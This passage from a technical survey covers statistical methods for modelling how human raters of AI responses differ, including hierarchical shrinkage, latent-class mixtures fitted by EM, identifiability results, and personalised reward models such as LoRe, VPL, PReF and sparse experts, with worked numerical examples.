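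They tested it on two small models. An automated judge compared each trained model's responses with those of a version that hadn't been trained on preferences. On PRISM, Pythia-2.8B's win rate rose from 51.1% with ordinary DPO to 59.6% with a lognormal distribution for β and 62.3% with a gamma distribution. On HH-RLHF, however, the gamma version lowered Pythia's win rate from 69.3% to 58.2% and a small Llama model's from 71.6% to 54.9%. A higher win rate shows that the training works better, but it isn't evidence that the method has measured differences between raters.

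Imai and colleagues also propose the variance of β as a measure of how much preferences differ within a dataset. It stayed higher on PRISM and Community Alignment than on HH-RLHF, as expected given their more diverse raters. But the average β also stayed higher on those datasets, and multiplying every β by the same number greater than 1 raises the variance without making raters less alike. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean would remove this effect.

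Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies the shrinkage formula to the way raters use a rating scale. A shared reward model gives each response a reward r, and each rater has a personal level c_a and slope k_a for turning rewards into scores:

$$\text{score}_a = c_a + k_a\, r + \text{noise}$$

A generous rater has a high c_a, and a rater who uses the whole scale has a high k_a. PEBS estimates both with a separate ordinary regression for each rater, then shrinks them towards the population averages with the factor τ²/(τ² + se²).

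For 1,394 PRISM participants, the hierarchical model reduced the typical error in predicting a new score from 25.5 to 23.3 points on the 100-point scale (8.6%). Most of the gain came from letting raters differ at all, since separate regressions without shrinkage already reached 23.7. Differences in level mattered much more than differences in slope, since adjusting only the level reduced the error by 7.5% and adjusting only the slope reduced it by 0.7%.

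Knowing how a rater uses the scale doesn't help predict which of two responses the rater will prefer. As long as the slope is positive, a response with a higher reward also gets a higher predicted score. The model therefore ranked 68.3% of pairs correctly both with and without PEBS. Two raters who weigh helpfulness and safety differently would still get the same predicted ranking of responses, because the shared reward model fixes the trade-off for both.

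With five or more ratings per rater, PEBS's shrinkage estimates predicted scores better than the pooled model, while separate regressions needed 20 ratings per rater to match the pooled model. With three ratings, PEBS did worse than the pooled model. Shrinkage should not do worse on average if the variances are known, so the likely reason is that three ratings are too few to estimate a rater's standard error.

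Raj also used the variances to forecast how much PEBS would help on other datasets. For four sets of numerical ratings, the forecasts were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual improvement. For MultiPref, where raters gave ordered preferences such as "slightly better", the forecast improvement was 18% and the actual improvement was 0.5%, so formulas that assume normal errors can fail badly on preference data. Researchers who use the factor B to plan a study of comparisons should first try it on simulated choices.

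Shrinkage improves predictions on average, but PEBS made them better for only 72% of raters and worse for the other 28%. Raj warns that raters with few ratings are pulled most strongly towards the average, and that they may come disproportionately from under-represented populations. If such a group also has unusual preferences, the model will underestimate how far those preferences differ from the average. The most direct remedy is to collect more judgments from the group's members.

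## Sorting raters into latent classes

A hierarchical model pulls its estimates of raters' weights towards the pool's average. If half of the pool puts helpfulness first and the other half puts safety first, hardly anyone is close to that average. A latent class model suits such a pool better. It assumes that raters belong to a small number of classes and that everyone in a class has the same weights. Researchers don't observe who belongs to which class, so they infer it from the raters' choices.

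Let π_k be the share of raters in class k and w_k the weights of that class. As before, d_at is the chosen response's advantage over the rejected one in the t-th pair that rater a judged. With K classes, the probability of all n of the rater's choices is

$$L_a = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{t=1}^{n} \sigma(w_k \cdot d_{at})$$

Statisticians call this a finite mixture of logit models. Its likelihood has the same form as the hierarchical likelihood, except that it sums over K lists of weights instead of integrating over all possible lists. With five criteria, two classes require 11 parameters (ten weights and one share) and three classes require 17, compared with 20 for a normal distribution with all its correlations.

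### Fitting the classes

The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm estimates both the raters' classes and each class's weights when researchers know neither in advance. It uses its current estimate of the weights to work out which class each rater probably belongs to, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the weights with a separate logistic regression for each class. It repeats these two steps in turn.

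1. Guess the weights of each class and set every share to 1/K.
2. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability γ_ak that rater a belongs to class k:

$$\gamma_{ak} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_t \sigma(w_k \cdot d_{at})}{\sum_{j} \pi_j \prod_t \sigma(w_j \cdot d_{at})}$$

3. Run one logistic regression per class on everyone's choices, counting each of rater a's choices γ_ak times.
4. Set each share π_k to the average of γ_ak over all raters.
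5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the likelihood stops rising.
6. Start again from other guesses, many times, and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

The two raters from the first example can serve as classes. A helpfulness class has weights of 1 on helpfulness and 1 on safety, and a safety class has weights of 0.5 and 2. When one response is 2 units more helpful and 1 unit less safe, the helpfulness class picks it with probability 0.73 and the safety class with probability 0.27. Suppose the classes are equally large and a rater picks the more helpful response in 4 of 5 such comparisons. The probability that this rater belongs to the helpfulness class is

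$$\frac{0.73^4 \times 0.27}{0.73^4 \times 0.27 + 0.27^4 \times 0.73} = 0.95$$

The probability also depends on each class's share of the pool. If the helpfulness class made up only 10% of the pool, the same five choices would give a probability of 0.69.

In practice the researchers don't know the 0.73 and 0.27 either. Suppose 1,000 raters, half from each class, each judge five such pairs, and their choices match the expected frequencies exactly. The algorithm starts from guesses of 0.60 for one class and 0.40 for the other.

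| Times the rater picked the more helpful response | Raters | Probability of helpfulness class, first round | Probability of helpfulness class, final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 202 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 193 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 193 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 202 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 105 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

With only one kind of pair, the regression in step 3 reduces to a weighted proportion. The helpfulness class's estimated probability of picking the more helpful response rises from 0.60 to 0.65, 0.70 and 0.72, then settles at 0.73. These pairs are enough to estimate each class's overall leaning, but not its two separate weights. Estimating the weights would also require ratings of other kinds of pairs, such as ones that differ only in helpfulness.

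If the algorithm had started at 0.50 for both classes, it would never have found them, because both regressions would return the same weights and every rater's probability would stay at 0.50. With more classes and criteria, the algorithm can also stop at a local peak, a solution that small changes can't improve although a better one exists elsewhere. This is the reason for step 6. It helps to record how many starts reach the best solution found, because if only one in fifty does, there may be a better one that no start has reached. The algorithm can also form a tiny class whose members' choices fit some set of weights perfectly. Those weights then grow without limit unless the regressions penalize large weights.

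Some methods simplify step 2 by placing each rater entirely in the most likely class. In the example, this hard assignment puts 12% of raters in the wrong class. It also exaggerates the difference between the classes, because it uses the same choices to sort raters and to estimate how often each class picks the more helpful response. The estimate for the helpfulness class comes out at 0.76 instead of 0.73. If all 1,000 raters tossed coins, hard assignment would still produce two classes, one picking the more helpful response 69% of the time and the other 31%. Using probabilities would bring both back to 50%. Researchers who prefer hard assignment can avoid this exaggeration by sorting raters on one part of their choices and estimating the weights from the rest.

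### When choices can reveal the classes

Fitting the model from more starting points can't help if a different set of classes explains the data equally well. Suppose each rater in the example judges only one pair. Half of all choices would favour the more helpful response, just as they would if every rater tossed a coin, and adding raters would not help distinguish the two explanations.

As with the hierarchical model, a second choice per rater shows that raters differ, because 30% of them pick the helpful response both times instead of the 25% expected if all raters were alike. Two choices don't determine the class sizes, since a 20% minority who pick the helpful response 96% of the time and a majority who pick it 38% of the time would also give 50% for one choice and 30% for two. A third choice distinguishes these cases, because the share of raters who pick the helpful response all three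 times is 20.5% if the classes are equal and 22.4% if one is the small minority. Raters rarely judge the same pair three times, but choices on different pairs can also distinguish the cases, since a class's weights apply to every pair.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a general version of the result for two choices. With choices coded as +1 or −1, the covariance between a rater's two answers to the same comparison equals the variance of raters' average answers. The paper calls this variance persistent disagreement. In the example it is 0.21, twice the difference between how often raters disagree with each other and how often they disagree with themselves. The proof requires the two answers to be independent for a given rater, so a rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it will inflate the estimate.

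An even split can also come from raters who have no preference but must pick something. To measure how common such raters are, Saravanan and colleagues added an option to abstain. They also simulated a system that had to decide whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalise, or ask for more information. The system did little better than chance with anonymous forced choices, and was reliably correct only when it had both repeated choices and abstentions.

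Varying the pairs doesn't always make up for having only one choice per rater. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a pool in which half the raters have weights w and the other half have weights −w. The two halves cancel out on every pair, so each response wins 50% of the time, whatever w is.

Chidambaram and colleagues solve this problem by asking raters to choose the best of three responses. Suppose the responses have helpfulness scores of 0, 1 and 2, and half the raters give helpfulness a weight of 1 while the other half give it a weight of −1. Raters who like helpfulness choose the three responses 9%, 24% and 67% of the time, and raters who dislike it do the reverse. Overall, the shares are 38%, 24% and 38%. Indifferent raters would choose each response a third of the time, so the low share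 for the middle response reveals the two groups. With weights of 2 and −2, that share would be only 12%. Using an earlier theorem from econometrics, the researchers show that one such choice from each of an unlimited number of raters can identify the whole distribution of weights, provided the responses vary enough. Choices among four responses, as in Community Alignment, have the same advantage over pairs.

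This depends heavily on the logit formula, which implies that adding a third response leaves the relative odds of the other two unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that critics often find this assumption too restrictive. If raters in a single class tended to avoid middle options, the model would wrongly split them into two opposing classes.

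Chidambaram and colleagues' proof covers only the case where each rater makes one choice and two equally large camps have exactly opposite preferences. Such an even split between exact opposites is unusual, and a second choice from each rater would reveal the two camps. The proof therefore doesn't support their broader conclusion that binary comparisons are fundamentally insufficient for learning diverse preferences, however large the dataset.

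*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies two classes that each follow a Bradley–Terry model with its own score for every item, assuming that nobody knows which comparisons came from the same person. With four items there are six win rates but seven unknowns (three free scores per class and one share), so the win rates can't determine the classes. With five items there are ten win rates and nine unknowns. The paper proves that five or more items are enough for generic identifiability, meaning that exceptions, such as two equally large classes with exactly opposite preferences, are a vanishingly small part of all possible cases.

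However, the theorem assumes unlimited data. A pool that is close to an exception may require an enormous sample, so anonymous comparisons are a poor substitute for rater identifiers.

A full ranking of several items contains more information, because all of it comes from one person. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, study mixtures of the model that extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. They prove that k classes are not identifiable from rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer items, and that two classes are identifiable from four. For m items, where m is at least six, they prove generic identifiability for up to

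$$\left\lfloor \tfrac{m-2}{2} \right\rfloor !$$

classes, which is 2 for six items, 6 for eight and 24 for ten.

The result casts doubt on a published analysis of an Irish election, which sorted voters into four blocs using rankings of five candidates. With four classes, the negative result applies whenever there are fewer than eight candidates, and five are also too few for the generic result to apply. Zhao and colleagues point out that quite different blocs might fit the rankings equally well.

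Identifiability is a minimum requirement and doesn't indicate how much data is enough. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) addresses this question for raters who compare items from a shared list. They reduce each rater's comparisons to a net-win vector, which records, for each item, how many more times the rater preferred it than rejected it. For 100 items, this replaces 4,950 possible comparisons with 100 numbers and removes much of the noise. They then cluster the vectors and estimate one set of scores per cluster, using separate samples of the comparisons for the two steps.

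With r types of rater, n raters and m items, their method needs on the order of

$$r \, \max(m, n) \, \log m \, \log^2 n$$

comparisons per type. If there are about as many raters as items, the number each rater must supply grows roughly with r², so going from two types to four quadruples it. The formula is useful for this kind of scaling but not for planning a study. With 1,000 raters, 1,000 items and two types, the exact condition in the theorem calls for about 340,000 comparisons per rater, and even then it guarantees only that no more than 14% of each cluster is wrong. Actual requirements should be far lower, and simulating choices from plausible classes is a better way to find them.

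Raters of AI responses rarely compare the same items, but researchers can build a similar summary from the criteria. For each rater and criterion, they subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's in every comparison and add up the differences. Clustering these totals gives sensible starting values for EM.

### Choosing the number of classes

Researchers usually fit models with one class, two classes, three and so on, and then compare them. Adding a class can't make the best fit worse, so the comparison has to penalise complexity. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

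$$\text{BIC} = -2 \ln L + q \ln R$$

Here L is the likelihood of all the choices, q is the number of parameters and R is the number of raters. Lower values are better. For the 1,000 raters in the example, going from one class to two lowers the first term by 344 and raises the penalty by only 14, so the two-class model has a much lower value. The ordinary likelihood-ratio test isn't valid here, because a single class is the same as two identical classes with any shares. Researchers can instead simulate many datasets from the one-class model and see how often a second class improves the fit as much as it does in the real data.

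Another approach is to infer each rater's class from some of their choices and use the class to predict the rest. This tests whether knowing a rater's class helps predict their judgments, which is what matters in most applications.

None of these methods proves that distinct classes exist. Suppose there are no classes, and raters' log-odds of picking the more helpful response follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.16. The next table shows how many of 100 raters we would then expect to pick the more helpful response a given number of times out of five.

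| Times picked | Two classes | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 11 |
| 4 | 20 | 18 |
| 3 | 19 | 21 |
| 2 | 19 | 21 |
| 1 | 20 | 18 |
| 0 | 11 | 11 |

Chance alone would produce larger differences than these. BIC would favour two classes over one in both pools. In the second pool, the two classes would just be the upper and lower halves of a continuous spread. As the sample grows, BIC will tend to favour more classes in such a pool, since each new class divides the spread more finely.

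A rater can have a high probability of belonging to a class and still fit it poorly. A rater who picks the more helpful response in 55 of 100 comparisons belongs to the helpfulness class with a probability above 0.9999, because the choices fit the safety class even worse. But members of the helpfulness class should pick it about 73 times, with a standard deviation of 4.4, so this rater fits neither class well. If many raters are this far from their class's average, the model is missing differences among members of the same class. Checking for this requires dozens of judgments per rater.

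Even in a well-supported solution, the classes have no natural order. The likelihood is the same whether the helpfulness class is called "class 1" or "class 2", and four classes have 24 equivalent labellings. The labels can therefore swap when researchers refit the model to resampled data to measure uncertainty. If they swap in half of the runs, averaging the results for "class 1" gives a class that picks the helpful response 50% of the time, even if no rater does so. Zhao and colleagues suggest putting the classes in a fixed order. For raters of AI responses, researchers could order the classes by their weight on safety before averaging, provided the classes differ clearly on it.

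### Classes or a continuous spread?

Andrews, Ansari and Currim (2002) found that, in simulations of product ratings, models with latent classes and models with normally distributed weights recovered individual weights about equally well. The two kinds of model can still produce very different results for raters of AI responses.

A latent class model estimates a rater's weights by averaging the class weights, with each class counted in proportion to the probability that the rater belongs to it. The estimate therefore can't lie outside the range of the class weights. If a rater picks the more helpful response in 95 of 100 comparisons, the corresponding log-odds are 2.9. A hierarchical model with the normal distribution from the table shrinks this to about 2.6. The two-class model's estimate can't go above 1, however many comparisons the rater makes.

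If raters' weights on one criterion are normally distributed, two classes can capture at most 64% of their variance, three at most 81% and five at most 92%. The number of classes needed rises quickly with the number of criteria. Dividing raters into high and low weights on each of five unrelated criteria takes 32 classes.

The normal distribution has the opposite weakness, since it shrinks members of a small camp too far towards the average. When there is little data per rater, the better model depends on the true shape of the population, which is hard to determine from so little data. A mixture of normal distributions allows both distinct camps and differences within them, but it has more parameters to estimate.

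Classes can still be useful when they only approximate the differences among raters. A company may be able to maintain three versions of a language model but not a separate one for every user, and three lists of weights are easier to inspect than a thousand.

### Language model training with rater types

Several alignment methods use classes of raters, usually called types, groups or clusters. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (*MaxMin-RLHF*, 2024) and Park, Liu and colleagues (*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, 2024) learn a separate reward for each group. Chidambaram and colleagues use a method called EM-DPO to train a separate language model for each type. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 2025) ask what a single language model can learn from a pool of several types.

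| Paper | What it assumes about raters | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | A preset number of groups, with each rater entirely in one | A single reward serves a group worse the smaller and more distinctive the group is |
| Park and colleagues | No true groups needed; each rater weighs shared, learned features | More clusters reduce the mismatch within clusters but increase estimation error |
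| Chidambaram and colleagues | A finite number of types, unrelated to which prompts a rater receives | One pairwise choice per rater can fail to identify types; choices among three can succeed |
| Shirali and colleagues | A finite number of types, each with its own reward | Anonymous choices can't reveal the ranking of responses by average reward |

Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate their theorem with two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times larger, the model predicted 72% of that group's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

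Their method sorts raters by hard assignment, then trains the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. On a pool of 60 simulated raters, it sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. This is an easy test, because GPT-4 had received explicit instructions about each group's preferences and the researchers set the number of groups correctly. In one experiment, the final model beat the original in 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. With a single reward trained on equal numbers from both groups, the figures were 56% and 52%.

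Helping the worst-off group requires comparing rewards between groups, but raters' choices provide no basis for this comparison. Suppose one group gives response A a reward of 2 and response B a reward of 0, while another gives A 0 and B 1. The lowest reward is 0 for both responses, so they tie. Choices depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to both of the second group's rewards would fit the data equally well. The first group would then be the worst off under either response, and A would win. Adding 10 to the first group's rewards instead would make B win. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this arbitrariness. Chidambaram and colleagues remove the effect of added constants by measuring how far each group falls short of the reward it would get from its own best model.

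EM-DPO follows the steps of the EM algorithm but trains language models instead of fitting weighted regressions, so repeating it from different starts takes a lot of compute. The published algorithm also begins with identical copies of one model and equal shares, the same kind of start that left the example stuck at 0.50. Something random, such as the order of the training data, has to make the copies diverge. EM-DPO also relies on the assumption about prompts, which probably fails for PRISM, where participants wrote their own.

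Of the four papers, Park and colleagues' makes the weakest assumption about groups. Their bound on the loss from clustering has one term that grows with the number of clusters, because each cluster has less data, and another that shrinks as the raters within a cluster become more alike. The best number of clusters balances these two terms, so it depends on the amount of data, even if raters don't form natural groups.

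One study tested clustering on human judgments of Reddit post summaries. It sorted the five most prolific raters, with 5,373 training comparisons each, into two clusters. With the language model LLaMA3 8B, the clustered reward models predicted held-out choices significantly better than a single reward model did. This is good evidence that the five people differed, but not that there are two types of rater, since almost any five people who differ will be easier to describe with two reward models than with one. Each rater also supplied enough data for a separate model, whereas clustering is most useful when raters supply little.

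Shirali and colleagues aim for a single language model that maximises the average reward over all types of rater. Suppose two equally common types have reward gaps of 3 and −1 between responses A and B, so the average gap is 1. They pick A with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.27, which average 0.61. A model fitted to their pooled choices understates the average gap, giving 0.45 instead of 1.

Knowing which choices came from the same rater allows a partial correction. With two choices from each rater, the method can estimate how much the reward gap varies between raters and adjust the training objective to account for it. An exact solution is possible if one rater of each type judges every pair. In the example, the two types agree on A 25.6% of the time and on B 3.5% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is e², and dividing the exponent by the number of types gives the correct average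 gap of 1. The same calculation works for any gaps, because σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z.

However, this method ignores every pair on which the types disagree, or 71% of the pairs in the example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, a training objective of this direct kind can find the right answer with unlimited data only if it discards the disagreements. They tested the approach on HH-RLHF prompts and responses, with three simulated types that preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%.

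One proposal uses all the data by learning a reward for each type of rater, averaging the rewards, and relabelling the comparisons with the average. This works only if researchers can recover the types. It also gives more influence to a type whose members merely choose more consistently, since consistent choices look the same as large weights.

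## Learning the criteria and the weights together

One approach is to learn a few reward functions that all raters share and give each rater their own weights on them. This is more efficient than training a separate reward model for each type of rater, which assumes that the types have nothing in common. The shared functions act as the criteria, and a neural network learns them from the same choices used to estimate the weights, so nobody has to name or score criteria first.

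### Reward features

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, replace the final layer of a reward model, which normally produces one score, with a layer that produces d scores. These are the reward features. If φ_A is the list of features for response A, the probability that rater a prefers A to B is

$$P_a(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(w_a \cdot (\varphi_A - \varphi_B))$$

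This is the logit choice model with learned features in place of scored criteria. A pooled reward model also adds up unnamed scores, but it has thousands of them, and a few dozen answers from one person are too few to estimate that person's weight on each. Estimating personal weights becomes feasible with 8 or 32 features.

Fitting takes two stages. In training, researchers use comparisons labelled with rater identifiers to adjust the network and all the raters' weights together, making the observed choices as probable as possible. In adaptation, they freeze the network and fit only a new rater's weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression on that rater's answers.

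Training is the harder stage because the weights multiply the features, which gives the likelihood many local peaks, as with latent classes. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same architecture, which they called PReF, in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They arrange the choices in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of responses, then use singular value decomposition to find the few patterns that best reproduce the table. Starting training from these patterns made the results much more stable between runs.

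This starting point requires several raters to judge the same pairs, because a column with a single entry gives no information about how raters differ. PRISM lacks this overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues added judgments by language models playing the part of raters, 50 per prompt. Using more than six features brought little improvement on this augmented data. The researchers chose each question for a new rater based on the earlier answers, picking the pair whose predicted outcome was most uncertain. Fifteen questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

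### More raters or more comparisons?

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how well a model's performance in training carries over to the whole population. The training data come from m raters who each judged n pairs. Let L_S be the model's average prediction loss on these data and L its average loss over the population, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|L - L_S| \le \frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

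V_within is the variance of the loss across a single rater's comparisons, averaged over raters. V_between is the variance of raters' average losses. Collecting more comparisons per rater reduces only the V_within term, so with a fixed number of raters the bound never reaches zero.

Suppose V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. If 100 raters make 150 judgments each, the bound is 0.042, and it stays at 0.042 even if each rater makes infinitely many judgments. If 750 raters make 20 judgments each, which is the same total as 100 raters making 150, the bound falls to 0.013.

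For a given budget, the bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a different rater. That would be a poor way to learn personal weights because, as with a hierarchical model, a single choice per rater reveals almost nothing about how raters differ. The bound can still be low because it limits only the gap between the two losses, and both can be high. The formula assumes a model fixed in advance. For a model selected by training, Barreto and colleagues derive a looser bound that grows with the variety of models the training could have selected. If all raters agree, allowing for personal weights only adds to that variety.

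### Tests on simulated raters

To test the method, Barreto and colleagues relabelled 60,829 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with the choices of simulated raters. They computed 13 properties of each response, such as its length, its share of adverbs and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated rater either liked or disliked each property and always chose the response with the higher total score. The model learned 32 features from the choices of 60 raters, without being given the 13 properties, and then adapted to 500 new raters.

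| Answers from each new rater | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A pooled model predicted 62.6% of the choices, so personal weights did worse than the pooled model with five answers and better with ten. Pulling each rater's weights towards the average, as the normal prior in a hierarchical model does, should prevent most of the loss with five answers. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea. It learns starting weights that all raters share, then adapts them to a new rater with only a few optimisation steps on that rater's answers. Training adjusts the starting weights and the features so that the adapted weights predict the rater's other answers well.

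Barreto and colleagues also kept the pooled model's features and refitted only its final layer for each new rater. With ten answers this reached 62.9%, hardly better than no adaptation. They conclude that features learned without rater identifiers don't capture how raters differ. But this method fits 1,024 weights per rater instead of 32, so ten answers may have been too few.

The simulated raters suit the method because they do add up properties and never make mistakes. In a second experiment, publicly available reward models served as the raters, and the adapted model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases. Those reward models reflect the average opinions of many people, so this experiment doesn't test the method on individuals either.

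### Tests on people

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested a closely related method on real raters. The name stands for low-rank reward modelling. It is "low-rank" because a table of every rater's reward for every response has a rank no higher than the number of features. Each rater's weights must be zero or positive and add up to 1.

They compared LoRe with an older method, variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced. In VPL, one network (the encoder) reads a rater's past comparisons and produces a probability distribution q(z) over a hidden code z for that rater. A second network computes a reward r(A, z) from the response and the code. For a comparison in which the rater chose A over B, training maximises

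$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\ln \sigma(r(A,z) - r(B,z))\right] - \text{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second penalises distributions that are far from a common prior p(z). The encoder produces a new rater's code directly, so no fitting is needed. However, the second network can combine z with the response in any way, so the numbers in z aren't weights on criteria.

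The table shows how well each method predicted the choices of raters who were absent from training.

| New raters | Answers from each | Pooled model | VPL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated, very diverse | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| 20 people judging summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| 643 PRISM participants | About 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 71.0% |

LoRe has an advantage on the simulated raters because Bose and colleagues gave them weights that are never negative and add up to 1, as LoRe assumes.

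LoRe beat the pooled model by 10 points on PRISM, which is surprising because four comparisons reveal very little about a person's weights. Some of the gain may come from a better reward for the average rater. The Reddit results are consistent with this. LoRe led the pooled model by 6.2 points when the training raters supplied 100 comparisons each, but by only 2.4 points when they supplied 150 each, mostly because the pooled model improved. A baseline that gave every new rater LoRe's features with the same average weights would show how much the personal weights contribute, but Bose and colleagues didn't include one.

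*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) is a stricter test because the two responses in each pair are equally good in general and differ only in how well they meet a particular user's needs. A better model of average preferences therefore shouldn't help. Leading reward models perform poorly on it.

The ranking of the methods also changes with the task. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), each method chose the best of 64 candidate texts for a user, and the choice was scored by its overlap with a reference text. On Amazon data, VPL scored 0.263, PReF 0.260 and LoRe 0.250. Shenfeld and colleagues compared VPL and PReF on raters simulated by language models. The two were about equal after 5 answers (78% for VPL and 77% for PReF), but PReF was ahead after 20 (85% against 80%), and VPL gained nothing between 10 and 20. Their paper describes these figures both as AUC and as win rates. Bose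 and colleagues also saw little improvement in VPL with more answers, which they attribute to its codes hardly changing.

Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a study with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 choices, and PReF used these to estimate their weights on features learned from simulated raters. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred a personalised response to GPT-4o's default one 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. A response tailored to a different volunteer would have been a useful control, because some changes may please nearly everyone.

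### Why the weights are hard to interpret

Barreto and colleagues write that each learned feature can be interpreted as a criterion, and each weight as how much a rater values it. The choices don't support this reading. Take any invertible matrix M, replace the features φ with Mφ, and replace every rater's weights w with (M⁻¹)ᵀw. Then

$$\left((M^{-1})^{\top} w\right) \cdot (M\varphi) = w^{\top} M^{-1} M \varphi = w \cdot \varphi$$

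Every rater's reward for every response stays the same, so the two versions fit any data equally well. This is often called the rotation problem, although M can stretch and skew the features as well as rotate them.

For the two raters from the first example, who weigh helpfulness (h) and safety (s) differently, a network could learn any of the following pairs of features.

| Learned features | A's advantage | First rater's weights | Second rater's weights |
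|---|---|---|---|
| h and s | (2, −1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 2) |
| h + s and h − s | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (1.25, −0.75) |
| h + s and 0.5h + 2s | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| h + s and 10s − 5h | (1, −20) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) |

In every row, the weighted sum is 1 for the first rater and −1 for the second, so every row gives the same predictions. But the raters seem to have nothing in common in the third row and seem almost identical in the fourth. Even the distance between two raters' weights is therefore arbitrary, and so are any clusters of raters with similar weights.

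Labelling the features afterwards doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Shenfeld and colleagues, who point out the ambiguity themselves, had GPT-4 describe the main directions of variation in their features. Labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" resembled the traits they had given their simulated raters. But the labels describe the directions along which the features vary most, and raters may not think in those terms.

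### What sparsity and named criteria can do

Researchers can add a rule that favours one version over the others. Shenfeld and colleagues penalise the sum of the squared weights, which makes training more stable and limits how large the weights can grow, but doesn't prevent rotation. If the features turn by 45 degrees, to (h + s)/√2 and (h − s)/√2, the two raters' weights become (1.41, 0) and (1.77, −1.06). The squares still add up to 2 for the first rater and 4.25 for the second.

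LoRe requires that weights not be negative and that they add up to 1, which rules out many transformations but not all. If no rater relies almost entirely on one feature, mixing the features slightly still leaves every rater with valid weights.

A sparsity penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, does distinguish between rotations, but it recovers the criteria only if raters attend to few of them. Suppose one rater cares only about helpfulness and another only about safety, with weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The penalty is 2 with the original features and 2.83 after the 45-degree turn, so minimising it selects the original features. The two raters in the table each care about both criteria. Their penalty is 4.5 with the original features and 4.24 after the turn, so minimising it would wrongly select the rotated features.

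Naming and scoring the criteria in advance removes the ambiguity, because the researchers have then fixed the features. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding such criteria, for instance safety and factuality, to the learned features. This can bring the ambiguity back. Let x be the scores on the named criteria, w a rater's weights on them and v the rater's weights on the learned features. For any matrix C,

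$$w \cdot x + v \cdot \varphi = (w - C^{\top} v) \cdot x + v \cdot (\varphi + Cx)$$

A learned feature can partly capture safety and so change every rater's apparent weight on safety. Researchers can prevent this by requiring the learned features to be uncorrelated with the named criteria.

### Sparse experts

Sparsity can also apply to the prompts on which a reward function is active. In a mixture-of-experts reward model, several reward functions, called experts, score each response. A small network called the router looks at the prompt and decides how much each expert counts:

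$$r(A) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(\text{prompt})\, r_k(A)$$

To adapt the model to a new rater, researchers retrain only the router. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, found that in ordinary models of this kind the router uses all experts almost equally and the experts behave much alike. They added three penalties to training. The first pushes the router to rely on few experts per prompt, the second pushes it to use all experts about equally overall, and the third discourages correlation between the experts' judgments.

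They tested this with five experts on prompts about academic, professional, cooking and fiction topics, without telling the model the topics. On average, 85% of the 50 prompts that most strongly activated an expert belonged to its main topic, compared with 61% without the penalties. Each expert was 5.6 points more accurate on its own topic than the average expert. The penalties lowered overall accuracy from 72.9% to 70.2%.

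The sparse model also adapted better. With 50 examples of a new preference from the RPR dataset, its accuracy rose by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 points for the same architecture without the penalties. These gains are measured from each model's own starting point, so they alone don't show which model ended up more accurate.

The experts are easier to describe than ordinary reward features, but their descriptions give topics rather than criteria. If adapting to a rater increases the cooking expert's weight, that rater's choices fit the standards learned from cooking questions. It remains unclear whether those standards favour brevity, warmth or precise instructions.

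### When to use learned features

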